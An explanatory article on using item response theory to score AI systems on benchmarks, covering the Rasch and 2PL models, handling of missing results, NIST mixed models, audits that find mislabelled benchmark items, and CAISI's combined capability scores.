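# Item response theory for combining AI test results and safety scores

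## What is item response theory, and how does it turn test results into a score?

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that use one table of test results to estimate both how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, developed it for human exams in the middle of the twentieth century, and tests such as the TOEFL, the GRE and the SAT rely on it. Since about 2016, researchers have also used it to score AI systems. Most AI systems are tested with something like a school exam, a long list of questions or tasks that are each marked right or wrong. The usual score is the fraction passed. An item response score uses the same results but also depends on how hard the attempted questions were.

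### The table of results and the pass rate

Every such test produces a response matrix, a table with a row for each system (the AI model, agent or vehicle under test) and a column for each item (a question, task, prompt or driving scenario). In the simplest case, each cell holds a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a failure. Stanford University's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, gives the dimensions of several dozen response matrices from real tests. The matrix for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across 14 subject areas, covers 48 systems and 12,257 questions. The one for SWE-bench Verified, in which systems repair faults in real software projects, covers 134 systems and 500 tasks. The one for the security part of AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, covers 28 systems and 949 items.

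On SWE-bench, each row is a language model plus a scaffold, the surrounding software that lets the model search files, use tools and recover from errors. A good part of the result may come from the scaffold, so any ability estimated from that row describes the model and scaffold together.

Real tables also have missing results. LiveCodeBench, a programming test that grows as new competition problems appear, covers 72 systems and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the cells have a result. The older systems attempted 713 or 880 problems because the rest did not exist yet.

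A system's pass rate is the share of its filled cells that hold a 1. Ranking systems by pass rate treats every item as worth the same. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) point out in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* that an item every system passes, or every system fails, does nothing to tell the systems apart, while an item that some pass and others fail helps a great deal. When systems have different missing cells, the ranking also assumes that a pass on one set of items is worth the same as a pass on another. A pass rate of 67% depends on the list of items as well as the system, and the same system would have a lower rate on a harder list.

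### The three formulas

The simplest item response model is the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), also called the Rasch model. It gives each system an ability, written θ, and each item a difficulty, written b, and places both on one scale. The chance that the system passes the item is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The chance that a system passes an item depends only on the gap between the system's ability and the item's difficulty, and it is 50% when the two are equal. Both are measured in logits. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by e (about 2.7), so a system that starts at even odds reaches 2.7 to 1 after one logit and 7.4 to 1 after two.

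The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination, written a, for each item:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Discrimination is how sharply the chance of passing an item rises with ability. An item with high discrimination separates systems just above its difficulty from those just below it, but separates systems poorly at other ability levels. When discrimination is low, the chance of passing changes little with ability, so a pass is weak evidence of high ability.

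The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor, written c, for lucky guesses:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

On a question with four options, c might be about 0.25. The difficulty is then the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is halfway between c and 1, which here is 62.5% rather than 50%.

| Gap θ − b, in logits | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
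| 2PL, a = 2 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 2PL, a = 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| 3PL, a = 1, c = 0.25 | 34% | 45% | 62.5% | 80% | 91% |

Even multiple-choice items do not always need a guessing floor. Lalor and colleagues tested for guessing on questions with three possible answers and found no significant guessing in any item they kept. Nobody can reliably pass an item if its answer key is wrong or its question makes no sense. For such items, *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021) replaces the floor with a ceiling on the curve, which limits even a very able system's chance of passing.

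### A worked example

Suppose a system passes two of three items with known difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. What is its ability under the 1PL?

The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the θ that makes the observed results most probable. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, derive the condition this leads to. Write Y for the result on an item, 1 or 0. Each item adds Y(θ − b) − log(1 + e^(θ − b)) to the logarithm of the likelihood, and the slope of that term as θ changes is Y − P, the observed result minus the expected one. The likelihood peaks where the slopes sum to zero. In other words, the expected number of passes has to equal the actual number:

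σ(θ + 1) + σ(θ) + σ(θ − 1) = 2.

We can solve this by trial and error. At θ = 0, the three chances are 73%, 50% and 27%, which add up to 1.5 expected passes, too few. At θ = 1, they are 88%, 73% and 50%, which add up to 2.1, slightly too many. At θ ≈ 0.80, they are 86%, 69% and 45%, which add up to 2.

The standard error depends on how sharply the likelihood peaks. Each item contributes information equal to P(1 − P), here 0.12, 0.21 and 0.25, for a total of 0.58. The standard error is one divided by the square root of that total, or about 1.3 logits. A rough 95% interval for the ability runs from −1.8 to 3.4, so three items provide very little information about ability. An item contributes the most information, 0.25, when the system has an even chance of passing it, which is why some testers choose items by their information.

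A second system passed two of three items with difficulties 0, 1 and 2. Each difficulty is one logit higher than in the first set, so the ability estimate is also one logit higher, at θ ≈ 1.80, with the same standard error. Both systems passed 67% of their items, but the model predicts that the second system would pass about 83% of the first set, while the first system would pass about 46% of the second.

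The two estimates are too imprecise to show that the second system is better. The standard error of the difference between them is about 1.9 logits, almost twice the difference. With a hundred times as many items at the same difficulties, each estimate's standard error would shrink to 0.13, and a difference of this size would be about five times its standard error.

The 1PL equation uses only the number of passes, so the estimate is the same whichever two of the three items the system passed. The 2PL multiplies each difference Y − P by the item's discrimination before setting the sum to zero, so a pass on a highly discriminating item raises the estimate more than a pass on a weakly discriminating one.

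If the first system had passed all three items, the equation would have no solution, because the expected number of passes approaches 3 as θ grows but never reaches it. The maximum likelihood estimate would then be infinite. For a system that fails every item, the estimate is negative infinity.

### When the difficulties are unknown

The item difficulties of a new test are unknown, so the analyst has to estimate them from the results of many systems. This step is called calibration, and the analyst usually has to estimate the systems' abilities at the same time. *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, 2016) describes a two-step routine due to the statistician Allan Birnbaum. The analyst starts with rough abilities, such as the number of items each system passed, and treats them as true to estimate the items' difficulties and discriminations.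 The analyst then treats those estimates as true to re-estimate the abilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. Under the 1PL, an item's estimated difficulty has to make the expected number of systems passing the item equal the actual number, which mirrors the condition for an ability.

Estimating difficulty and ability from the same results is not circular, even though hard items are the ones that only able systems pass, and able systems are the ones that pass hard items. Under the 1PL, the difference in difficulty between two items can be estimated without knowing any system's ability. Among systems that passed exactly one of two items, A and B, the odds that it was A are e^(b_B − b_A), whatever the systems' abilities, because θ cancels. If 73 systems passed only A and 27 passed only B, then B is harder by an estimated ln(73/27), or about 1.0 logit.

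#### Fixing the zero

The results determine only the differences between abilities and difficulties. If the analyst adds 5 to every ability and every difficulty, each θ − b stays the same, and so does each predicted chance. Infinitely many sets of numbers fit equally well, so the analyst has to choose one by convention. Common choices are to set the average ability to zero, set the average difficulty to zero, or fix the difficulty of one reference item. The 2PL also needs a convention for the unit, because doubling every θ and b while halving every a leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts usually set the standard deviation of the abilities to 1.

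An ability of zero is therefore a reference point on the scale, not a lack of ability. If the convention sets the average ability to zero, a system at zero is average among the systems in the calibration. If a later calibration includes a batch of stronger systems, the other systems' numbers fall even though those systems have not got worse. Differences in ability are meaningful on this scale but ratios are not, so a system at 2 is not twice as able as a system at 1, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

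#### Linking systems through shared items

The same arithmetic explains why systems need items in common. If one laboratory tests ten systems on one set of items and another tests ten other systems on a completely different set, adding 5 to the abilities and difficulties in the first group alone changes no prediction. The results therefore cannot show whether the first ten systems are stronger or had easier items.

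A set of items that both groups attempted removes this freedom, because each shared item must have the same difficulty for both. Psychometricians call this linking. In the worked example, 0.80 and 1.80 were comparable because the difficulties were known and all on one scale. In LiveCodeBench, the older problems provide the link, since both old and new systems have attempted them. Linking works only to the extent that the shared items really do have the same difficulty for both groups. If the older problems have leaked into the training data of the newer systems, those systems will pass them more often and their ability will be overestimated.

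#### Methods of estimation and the effect of priors

There are several standard ways to carry out the estimation:

- Joint maximum likelihood treats all the abilities and difficulties as fixed unknowns and searches for the combination that makes the whole table most probable.
- Conditional maximum likelihood extends the two-item calculation above to a whole test, by working only with comparisons from which the abilities cancel, and it is available only for the 1PL.
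- Marginal maximum likelihood treats abilities as draws from a population, usually bell-shaped, and averages over it, most often with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between working out each system's probable abilities and updating the items.
- Maximum a posteriori estimation adds prior beliefs about plausible values and finds the single most probable set of numbers.
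- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws thousands of plausible sets of numbers, and the spread among them measures the uncertainty.
- Variational inference approximates that spread with simpler distributions, which makes it practical for very large tables.

Joint maximum likelihood gives biased estimates of item difficulty, and testing more systems does not remove the bias if the number of items stays fixed. Truong and Koyejo consider the bias small in practice once a test has more than about a hundred items, as most AI benchmarks do.

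The last three methods on the list use priors. A prior is a probability distribution for a quantity before any results come in. A standard choice for abilities is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. It pulls estimates towards zero, strongly when there are few results. With this prior, the most probable ability of the first system in the worked example falls from 0.80 to 0.30, and that of the second falls from 1.80 to 0.70. The gap between them shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4 logits because three results per system carry less information than the prior does. A system that passes all three items in the first set gets 0.93 instead of infinity. With several hundred well-matched items, the prior would hardly affect the estimates.

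Priors can also hide the lack of a link between two sets of results. If the two laboratories with no items in common analyzed their results together using one prior for all twenty systems, they would get twenty scores that appear to be on a single scale. Comparisons between the two groups of systems would depend entirely on the prior's assumption that both groups came from the same population.

### The three assumptions

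In their historical review, *Item Response Theory*, Sijtsma and Junker (2006) give two general assumptions of the modern theory. The first is that results are independent given ability, and the second is that the chance of passing does not fall as ability rises. The models above also assume that a single ability lies behind all the results.

The assumption of a single ability is probably the most doubtful of the three for AI. If a test mixes mathematics with coding, a system that is good at mathematics and poor at coding will beat a rival on some items and lose to it on others, and a single θ cannot reproduce that pattern. Even quite narrow tests can involve more than one ability. Lalor and colleagues studied a small language task in which the test-taker judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They found that the three kinds of answer behaved like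 three separate abilities, so they had to build a scale for each. Models with several abilities exist, but they require estimating more numbers and reporting more than one score.

Independence given ability means that once θ is known, the result on one item doesn't help predict the result on another. Items that share a reading passage or a prompt template tend to violate this, since a system that misreads the passage will fail them all. The estimate then counts one piece of evidence several times, so its standard error is too small. Analysts check for this by looking for pairs of items whose results remain correlated after accounting for ability.

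A wrong answer key can break the assumption that the chance of passing an item never falls as ability rises, because better systems give the correct answer and are marked wrong. In SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, one question asked why demand for rentals had decreased, but the recorded answer was that demand for higher-quality housing had increased. Rodriguez and colleagues had allowed discrimination to fall below zero to catch bad items, and this question had the most negative value. In most applications, researchers keep discrimination positive and discard items that do not fit.

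A person may answer the same question differently on another day, but a language model set to choose its most probable word each time will usually give the same answer. The model's "chance" of passing an item is best read as the share it would pass among many items of the same difficulty. Other systems vary from one attempt to the next, so an evaluator can measure the chance directly by giving them the same item hundreds of times. Nobody can do this with people, because they remember the question. According to Stanford University's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, AI evaluators can therefore test properties of the scale that psychometricians could only assume.

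### From human exams to AI systems

The mathematics is older than its use in exams. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to place attitudes and preferences on a numerical scale using people's comparisons of pairs. Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, published a theory of test scores in 1952 that used curves based on the bell curve. Birnbaum replaced these with the logistic curve σ, which was much easier to compute, and a 1968 textbook by Lord and Melvin Novick brought his models to a wide readership. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the 1PL in a 1960 book. Use became widespread only in the late 1970s and 1980s, when personal computers made the estimation practical.

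Rasch's followers and other psychometricians have long disagreed about what to do when items differ in discrimination. Under the 1PL, the ratio of two systems' odds on an item is e^(θ₁ − θ₂) for every item, so the comparison does not depend on which items are chosen. Rasch considered this a requirement of measurement, and his followers would discard items that do not fit. The others would keep those items and switch to the 2PL, because they think a model should describe the data and that discarding items loses information. But under the 2PL, one logit of ability changes the odds by a different amount on each item, so the comparison does depend on the items. This may not matter much for ranking systems, but it matters more for claims that one improvement was twice as large as another.

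Many AI leaderboards also use the 1PL formula for their ratings. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry modelled the chance that one competitor beats another as σ(θ₁ − θ₂), which is the 1PL with an opponent's strength in place of an item's difficulty. Arpad Elo's chess ratings follow the same curve, scaled so that one logit equals about 174 points. After each game a player's rating changes in proportion to the actual result minus the expected one, the same difference that determined the ability in the worked example. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous systems and vote for the better one, has used Elo ratings to rank the systems. A system rated 174 points above another should win about 73% of the votes between them. These ratings measure which answers voters prefer, and those may not be the correct ones.

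Two studies from 2016 brought the theory to machine learning proper, in opposite ways. In one, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used 128 classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) from 15 families as the examinees, and treated each example in a data set as an item. They also added seven artificial classifiers, including one that was always right, one that was always wrong and three that answered at random. As one would hope, the estimated difficulty of each example tracked the share of classifiers that got it wrong. But they warn that the other quantities became hard to interpret, especially when the artificial classifiers were included.

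Lalor and colleagues calibrated a test on people and then used it to score a neural network. They took 180 sentence pairs from SNLI, a large collection used to train and test language software, and had about 1,000 online workers answer each half. They kept 124 items after removing those that violated the model's assumptions. On the easier pairs, where the second sentence followed from the first, the network had a pass rate of 96.5% but an ability of −0.133, slightly below the average worker, because nearly everyone found those items easy. On the harder pairs, where the second sentence contradicted the first, its pass rate was only 78.9%, but its ability was 1.777, above about 96% of the workers. The reversal is large, although the comparison is not quite exact because the pass rates covered all the eligible pairs and the abilities covered only the items that were kept.

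Recruiting a thousand people for every test is expensive, and later work has mostly calibrated items on AI systems. Rodriguez and colleagues did this for the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard, with 161 systems, 11,873 questions and about 1.9 million results. To check their four item response models, they hid 10% of the results and predicted them from the rest. All four models beat a conventional regression on their main measure. They also ranked the systems on two separate samples of questions and measured how well the rankings agreed. Rankings by ability agreed better than rankings by pass rate at every sample size, especially in small samples. Rodriguez and colleagues call the improvement modest.

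*Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) applied the method to 29 data sets, using results from 18 systems, and found that SNLI no longer distinguished between the strongest systems. *Item Response Theory for Natural Language Processing*, a 2024 conference tutorial by Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, noted an increase in such work. Some more recent studies use IRT models to check the tests themselves. Stanford University describes a 2025 study in which Sang Truong and colleagues searched nine benchmarks for items whose results did not fit the 1PL. Human experts confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. The faults included wrong answer keys and a grader that rejected "$7.00" where it expected "7". *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) continues this work.

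## When does a difficulty-adjusted score say something different from a pass rate?

If every system attempts every item, the 1PL ranks the systems in the same order as the pass rate. The order can differ when the model lets items vary in discrimination, and it can differ a great deal when systems have attempted different items.

### When every system takes every item

Under the 1PL, a system's estimated ability is the θ at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. The expected number always rises with θ, and when all the systems take the same items, it is the same function of θ for each system. The ability estimates therefore rank the systems in the same order as their pass rates, including ties. Using the same prior for every system changes the estimates but not their order.

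All the systems faced the same set of item difficulties, so there is no difference between them to adjust for, and a difficulty-adjusted score gives no extra credit for passing the harder items.

A difficulty-adjusted score spaces systems differently from a pass rate. If every item has a difficulty of zero, a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 60% is a gain of 0.4 logits, while a rise from 89% to 99% is a gain of 2.5 logits. The ranking is the same on both scales, but an improvement that is larger than another on one scale may not be larger on the other.

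*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) sets out a proof of the converse, that if the number of passes contains everything the results can reveal about ability, and results are independent given ability, then the 1PL must hold. Take two sets of results that differ only in that one has a pass on item A and a failure on item B, and the other has the reverse. Their totals are equal, so the ratio of their probabilities must not depend on ability. That ratio is the odds of passing A divided by the odds of passing B. If it is the same at every ability, the log-odds of the two items always differ by a constant, which is the difference in their difficulties under the 1PL. Anyone who treats the pass rate as a full measure of ability therefore accepts the 1PL's assumptions, while someone who uses it only to describe performance on one list of questions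 does not.

The two rankings also agree closely on real results. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, gave 20 systems four mathematics competitions of 30 questions each, with 80 attempts at every question. They then ranked the systems with 72 methods, including item response models, voting rules and chess-style ratings. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and 0 when they agree on only half the pairs. The other methods' average agreement with the plain pass rate was between 0.93 and 0.95, depending on the competition. A τ of 0.94 means that about 6 of the 190 pairs of systems are ordered differently. Between 19 and 34 methods gave exactly the same order as the pass rate. On one competition, a version of the 1PL scored 0.997, the value a single tied pair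 would produce. Some of the methods that differed most from the pass rate explicitly give more weight to harder questions, which the 1PL does not do.

The number of attempts per question affected the rankings more than the choice of formula did. When Hariri and colleagues used only one attempt per question, even the best method on each competition had an agreement of only 0.78 to 0.86 with the 80-attempt ranking, which means 13 to 21 pairs of models were in the wrong order.

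#### What changes under the 2PL

Because the 2PL weights passes by discrimination, it ranks systems on complete results by a weighted total. Suppose that a test has one item with a discrimination of 2 and three with a discrimination of 0.5. A system that passes only the first item has a weighted total of 2, and a system that passes only the other three has 1.5. The 2PL ranks the first system higher, although its pass rate is 25% and the other's is 75%. Difficulty still has no effect on the order. (With a guessing floor it does have one, because a pass on an item far above a system's ability was probably a guess and counts for less.)

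If the 2PL is correct, reversals this large should be rare on a long test, because a more able system has a better chance on every item and, with enough items, will also have the higher pass rate. The two rankings should differ mainly for systems of similar ability, where the weighted total makes better use of limited results. If they differ a lot on a long and complete test, I would first suspect a problem with the 2PL. The discriminations may be badly estimated, or the test may measure several abilities.

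### When results are missing

Pass rates become misleading when some systems have attempted mostly easy items and others mostly hard ones. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives a simple example. System A has an ability of 2.0 and attempted only items of difficulty 1.0. System B has an ability of −0.5 and attempted only items of difficulty −1.5. Each system's ability is one logit above the difficulty of its items, so with a discrimination of 1 both pass about 73%, even though A is 2.5 logits more able. B would have passed about 18% of A's items, and A would have passed about 97% of B's.

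An item response model can recover the difference only if other systems have attempted both kinds of item, which links the two sets.

#### Kang's simulations

To test how much this matters, Kang simulated tests in four domains, choosing the true abilities, difficulties and discriminations for each and generating passes and failures from the 2PL. The response matrix was complete for language tasks and had gaps in the other three domains. Kang then ranked the systems by average pass rate and by a fitted 2PL, and compared both rankings with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions.

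| Simulated domain | Systems | Items | Cells filled | Range of difficulty, in logits | Correlation with true ranking: averaging | Correlation with true ranking: 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 12 | 8 | 100% | 1.6 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 10 | 6 | 65% | 2.5 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Automated driving | 10 | 6 | 60% | 2.5 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 8 | 6 | 67% | 3.5 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

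In the driving simulation, the items were six environments, from a sunny suburb to a snowy intersection, and each system had 1,000 trials in each environment where it was tested. Kang included a weak system that drove only in the three easiest environments and an excellent one that drove only in the harder ones. Based on Kang's parameters, the weak system should pass about 57% of its trials in the easy environments, but only about 30% if it drove in all six. Averaging pass rates moved the excellent system from first place to second. The ranking errors were larger for security products, where one product fell from second place to fifth and another rose from third to first.

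These four cases differ in several ways, so Kang also ran a grid of 150 conditions that varied the share of empty cells from 0 to 70% and the range of difficulty from 0.5 to 5 logits. For each condition, Kang generated 15 data sets with random gaps and 15 with difficulty-biased gaps, all with 10 systems, 10 items and 100 trials per filled cell.

With difficulty-biased gaps, the correlation for averaging fell as low as 0.24, in the condition with the most empty cells and the widest range of difficulty, while the correlation for the 2PL stayed at 0.993 or above in every condition. With random gaps, the correlation for averaging never fell below 0.77. But across all the conditions with at least 40% of cells empty, averaging still had a mean correlation of about 0.88 with difficulty-biased gaps and 0.94 with random ones.

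Even random gaps distort pass rates somewhat here, because a system that attempts only three or four of the ten items can easily get an easy set by chance. On a test with thousands of items, this luck would mostly average out, but gaps that depend on difficulty would distort pass rates just as much. LiveCodeBench may have such gaps, since its older systems never attempted the newer problems. If the newer problems are harder, the older systems' pass rates are too high.

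Kang calls the pattern a "scaling law", but a formula based only on the share of empty cells multiplied by the range of difficulty explained just 59% of the variation in ranking error. Kang accepts that the exact form is unknown. As a rule of thumb, Kang recommends using an item response model whenever less than 95% of the table is full or the range of difficulty is large, and reporting the average as well. The second condition seems too strict for ranking, because averaging did well on complete tables in Kang's results, whatever the range of difficulty.

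#### Did the simulation assume its own conclusion?

The main objection is that Kang generated the data from the 2PL and then found that the 2PL worked. Kang replies that this was deliberate, because only a simulation has a known true ranking and the aim was to isolate one way averaging fails. Kang also notes that both methods received the same data. Kang says that validation on real trial-by-trial results is still necessary, and does not claim that real tests follow the 2PL.

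This reply works for the criticism of averaging, which hardly depends on the 2PL. If some systems get easier items, their averages will be too high. The reply works less well for the 2PL's near-perfect scores, which show what happens when a single ability lies behind the results, the curves have the right shape, and each filled cell contains at least 100 trials. Many AI tests have one trial per cell and mix several skills.

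The simulations also leave out gaps caused by selective publication. If a developer publishes a test result only when it is good, the gap depends on the result itself and not just on the item's difficulty. The 2PL would treat the published results as typical and overestimate the system's ability. Kang warns in general terms that some patterns of missing results can still bias the estimates.

### One list of questions, or all questions like them?

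Even with a complete table, a difference in pass rates may not hold for other questions of the same kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues address this problem in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a February 2026 report for the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the agency's website, evaluators often report one accuracy figure without saying whether it measures benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the test's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions from which the test might have come. The best estimates of the two are often nearly the same, but their uncertainty differs.

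A system that always passes the same 140 of a test's 200 questions and always fails the other 60 has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 70%. That figure has no uncertainty, because repeating the test would give the same result. The system's generalized accuracy is much less certain, because a different 200 questions might have been easier or harder for it. The usual 95% interval for generalized accuracy would be about 70% plus or minus 6 points. Two systems can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when there is only weak evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy.

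The report's proposed tool is the generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that can treat each question's difficulty as a random draw from a bell curve. The 1PL can take this form. Keller and colleagues used mixed models to analyze the results of 22 language models on three tests: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (an exam in many languages).

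On GPQA-Diamond, they compared the mixed model with two simpler methods. The most common method averages the scores over all questions and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error. For benchmark accuracy, this gave intervals that were much too wide, because it treats differences between questions as noise. For generalized accuracy, the same intervals were valid, but running several trials per question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. The accuracy estimates were similar under all the methods, so on this complete data set the mixed model's gain was in precision, and it required more assumptions. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these against the data.

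A mixed model can also distinguish between two situations that produce the same pass rate. A group of systems averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied more from one question to another but less across repeated attempts at the same question. This difference matters to a user who needs reliable answers.

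#### Can experts' labels replace calibration?

The results for GPQA-Diamond suggest that adjusting scores with the question writers' own difficulty labels would not work. The writers had labelled each question as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduate students or suitable for experts, but the three groups had nearly the same median estimated difficulty. The estimates did differ by subject, with chemistry questions clearly harder for the systems than physics or biology questions. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions difficult, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Either way, the adjustment would correct for differences that barely affect the systems. The results are also a reason for caution about scales calibrated on people, like the one Lalor and colleagues built in 2016.

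### Finding faulty and useless items

Wrong answer keys and other faults in a test can change rankings a lot when scores are close together. Many systems score near the top on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning system, ranked third from the bottom before other researchers revised the test and second from the top afterwards.

The search for faulty items mentioned earlier uses the link between the pass rate and the 1PL. If the 1PL holds, systems that pass one item should be at least as likely as others to pass any other item. An item is therefore suspect if passing it tends to go with failing the rest of the test. On GSM8K, this check led an expert to 16 faulty questions that the earlier revision had missed.

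One suspicious item came from AIR-Bench, a safety test. The item was a request for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", slang for a woman, and was supposed to detect negative stereotypes. Systems that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher. A good item can also look suspicious if it measures a different skill from the rest of the test, so a person still has to check each one.

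#### The 2026 audit

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, by Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the AI company Writer, describes a larger search. They collected answers from 114 systems to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Some test mathematics and science, and others test whether a system can pick the best of several responses. On 1,685 items (8%), every system that generates text gave the same answer. They removed these items and 137 others where the most common answer was tied or invalid.

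They first estimated the systems' abilities from 16,300 items whose results were consistent with the general ranking. They then held those abilities fixed and fitted two curves to each of the 19,164 remaining items. One had a ceiling of 1, so a sufficiently able system would always agree with the answer key. The other had a ceiling of 0, so agreement would fall towards zero as ability rose. They flagged an item as probably mislabelled if the second curve fitted better.

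This flagged 874 items, about 5%. Of these, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items that were not flagged. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong answer key. In one flagged item, the response marked as better claimed that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. Some errors came from automatic labelling rules, and others had passed unnoticed from older benchmarks into newer ones.

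A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest systems disagreed with the key, did nearly as well, at 91.5% compared with 95%. Most of the signal therefore comes from strong systems disagreeing with the key, and the item response model adds a modest improvement. Its advantage also depends on having many systems. Its precision among the top 100 items was 98% with all 114 systems, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. With seven systems, counting disagreements did slightly better.

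These percentages depend on the judgment of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI system, which Land and Bikel used to decide which keys were wrong because checking 20,000 items by hand was impractical. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 systems barely changed the results, but strong systems may share mistakes, in which case the judge and the method would be wrong about the same items. The six flagged items from GPQA-Diamond show how this could happen. Land and Bikel treated that test's keys as correct because experts had written and checked them. On those items, weak systems seemed to guess while strong ones converged on the same tempting wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a wrong key. A flag is therefore a reason to review an item, but it isn't enough to justify changing the key.

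The flagged items also helped identify a suspicious system. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores other systems' responses, agreed with 78% of the answer keys that were probably wrong on the tests of response quality, compared with 38% for similar systems. It may have seen the items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. If 5% of a test's keys were wrong, this gap would add two percentage points to its pass rate. Its 2PL score would probably rise less, because items with wrong keys tend to have low discrimination and so receive little weight.

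#### Items that are too easy or impossible

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, looked for other weaknesses in 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, using results from 12 systems. They used a neural network to estimate each item's difficulty, discrimination, guessing floor and ceiling. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best systems had abilities above 3.0. If an item has a discrimination of 1 and no floor or ceiling, a system two logits above it passes it 88% of the time, so most items could reveal little about further progress. The systems included DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, which newer ones have long overtaken, so the items are probably even less useful now.

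Zhou and colleagues also found many items with unusually high guessing floors, which they take as a warning that the answers may have leaked into training data. An easy item that weak systems can solve without having seen the answer might look much the same. Low ceilings were common in GPQA-Diamond and in TheoremQA, a test of university-level theorems. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to badly designed questions.

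Twelve systems are very few for drawing conclusions about individual items. They can produce only 4,096 different patterns of passes and failures, so most of the 41,871 items must share a pattern with others and can't be told apart from them by the results. Averages over a whole benchmark are more believable, but a low ceiling may only mean that a question was too hard for all twelve systems. The later audit, which included much stronger systems, found just six of 165 GPQA-Diamond items on which able systems disagreed with the answer key, which suggests that many of the test's apparently impossible questions were simply difficult.

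## How are many benchmarks combined into one capability score?

Most benchmarks stop separating the best systems within a few years, and some within months, as Ho, Denain and colleagues note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). To compare systems released years apart, evaluators therefore have to put easy old benchmarks and hard new ones on the same scale.

An evaluator who has the result of every task can treat each task as an item and fit an item response model to one large response matrix. But many developers publish only an overall pass rate for each benchmark. The evaluator can then treat each benchmark as one item with its own difficulty, and the pass rate as the result. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works with individual tasks, while Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, works with whole benchmarks.

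### Tasks as items: the CAISI evaluations

In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight system, which anyone can download and run. CAISI took results from 35 systems on 16 benchmarks in five domains, and controlled the scaffold and the amount of text each system could process. It then fitted the 1PL, which it chose for its simplicity and predictive accuracy. The table gives the results of three systems on nine of the benchmarks, with their difficulty-adjusted scores in the last row.

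| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
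| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All five | Score in points | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

These benchmarks differ greatly in length. OTIS-AIME-2025 has 30 problems and CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hacking challenges, so if every task counted equally, the long benchmarks would dominate the score. CAISI instead weighted the five domains equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. One OTIS-AIME problem therefore counts 9.5 times as much as one hacking challenge if the two benchmarks' domains contain the same number of benchmarks.

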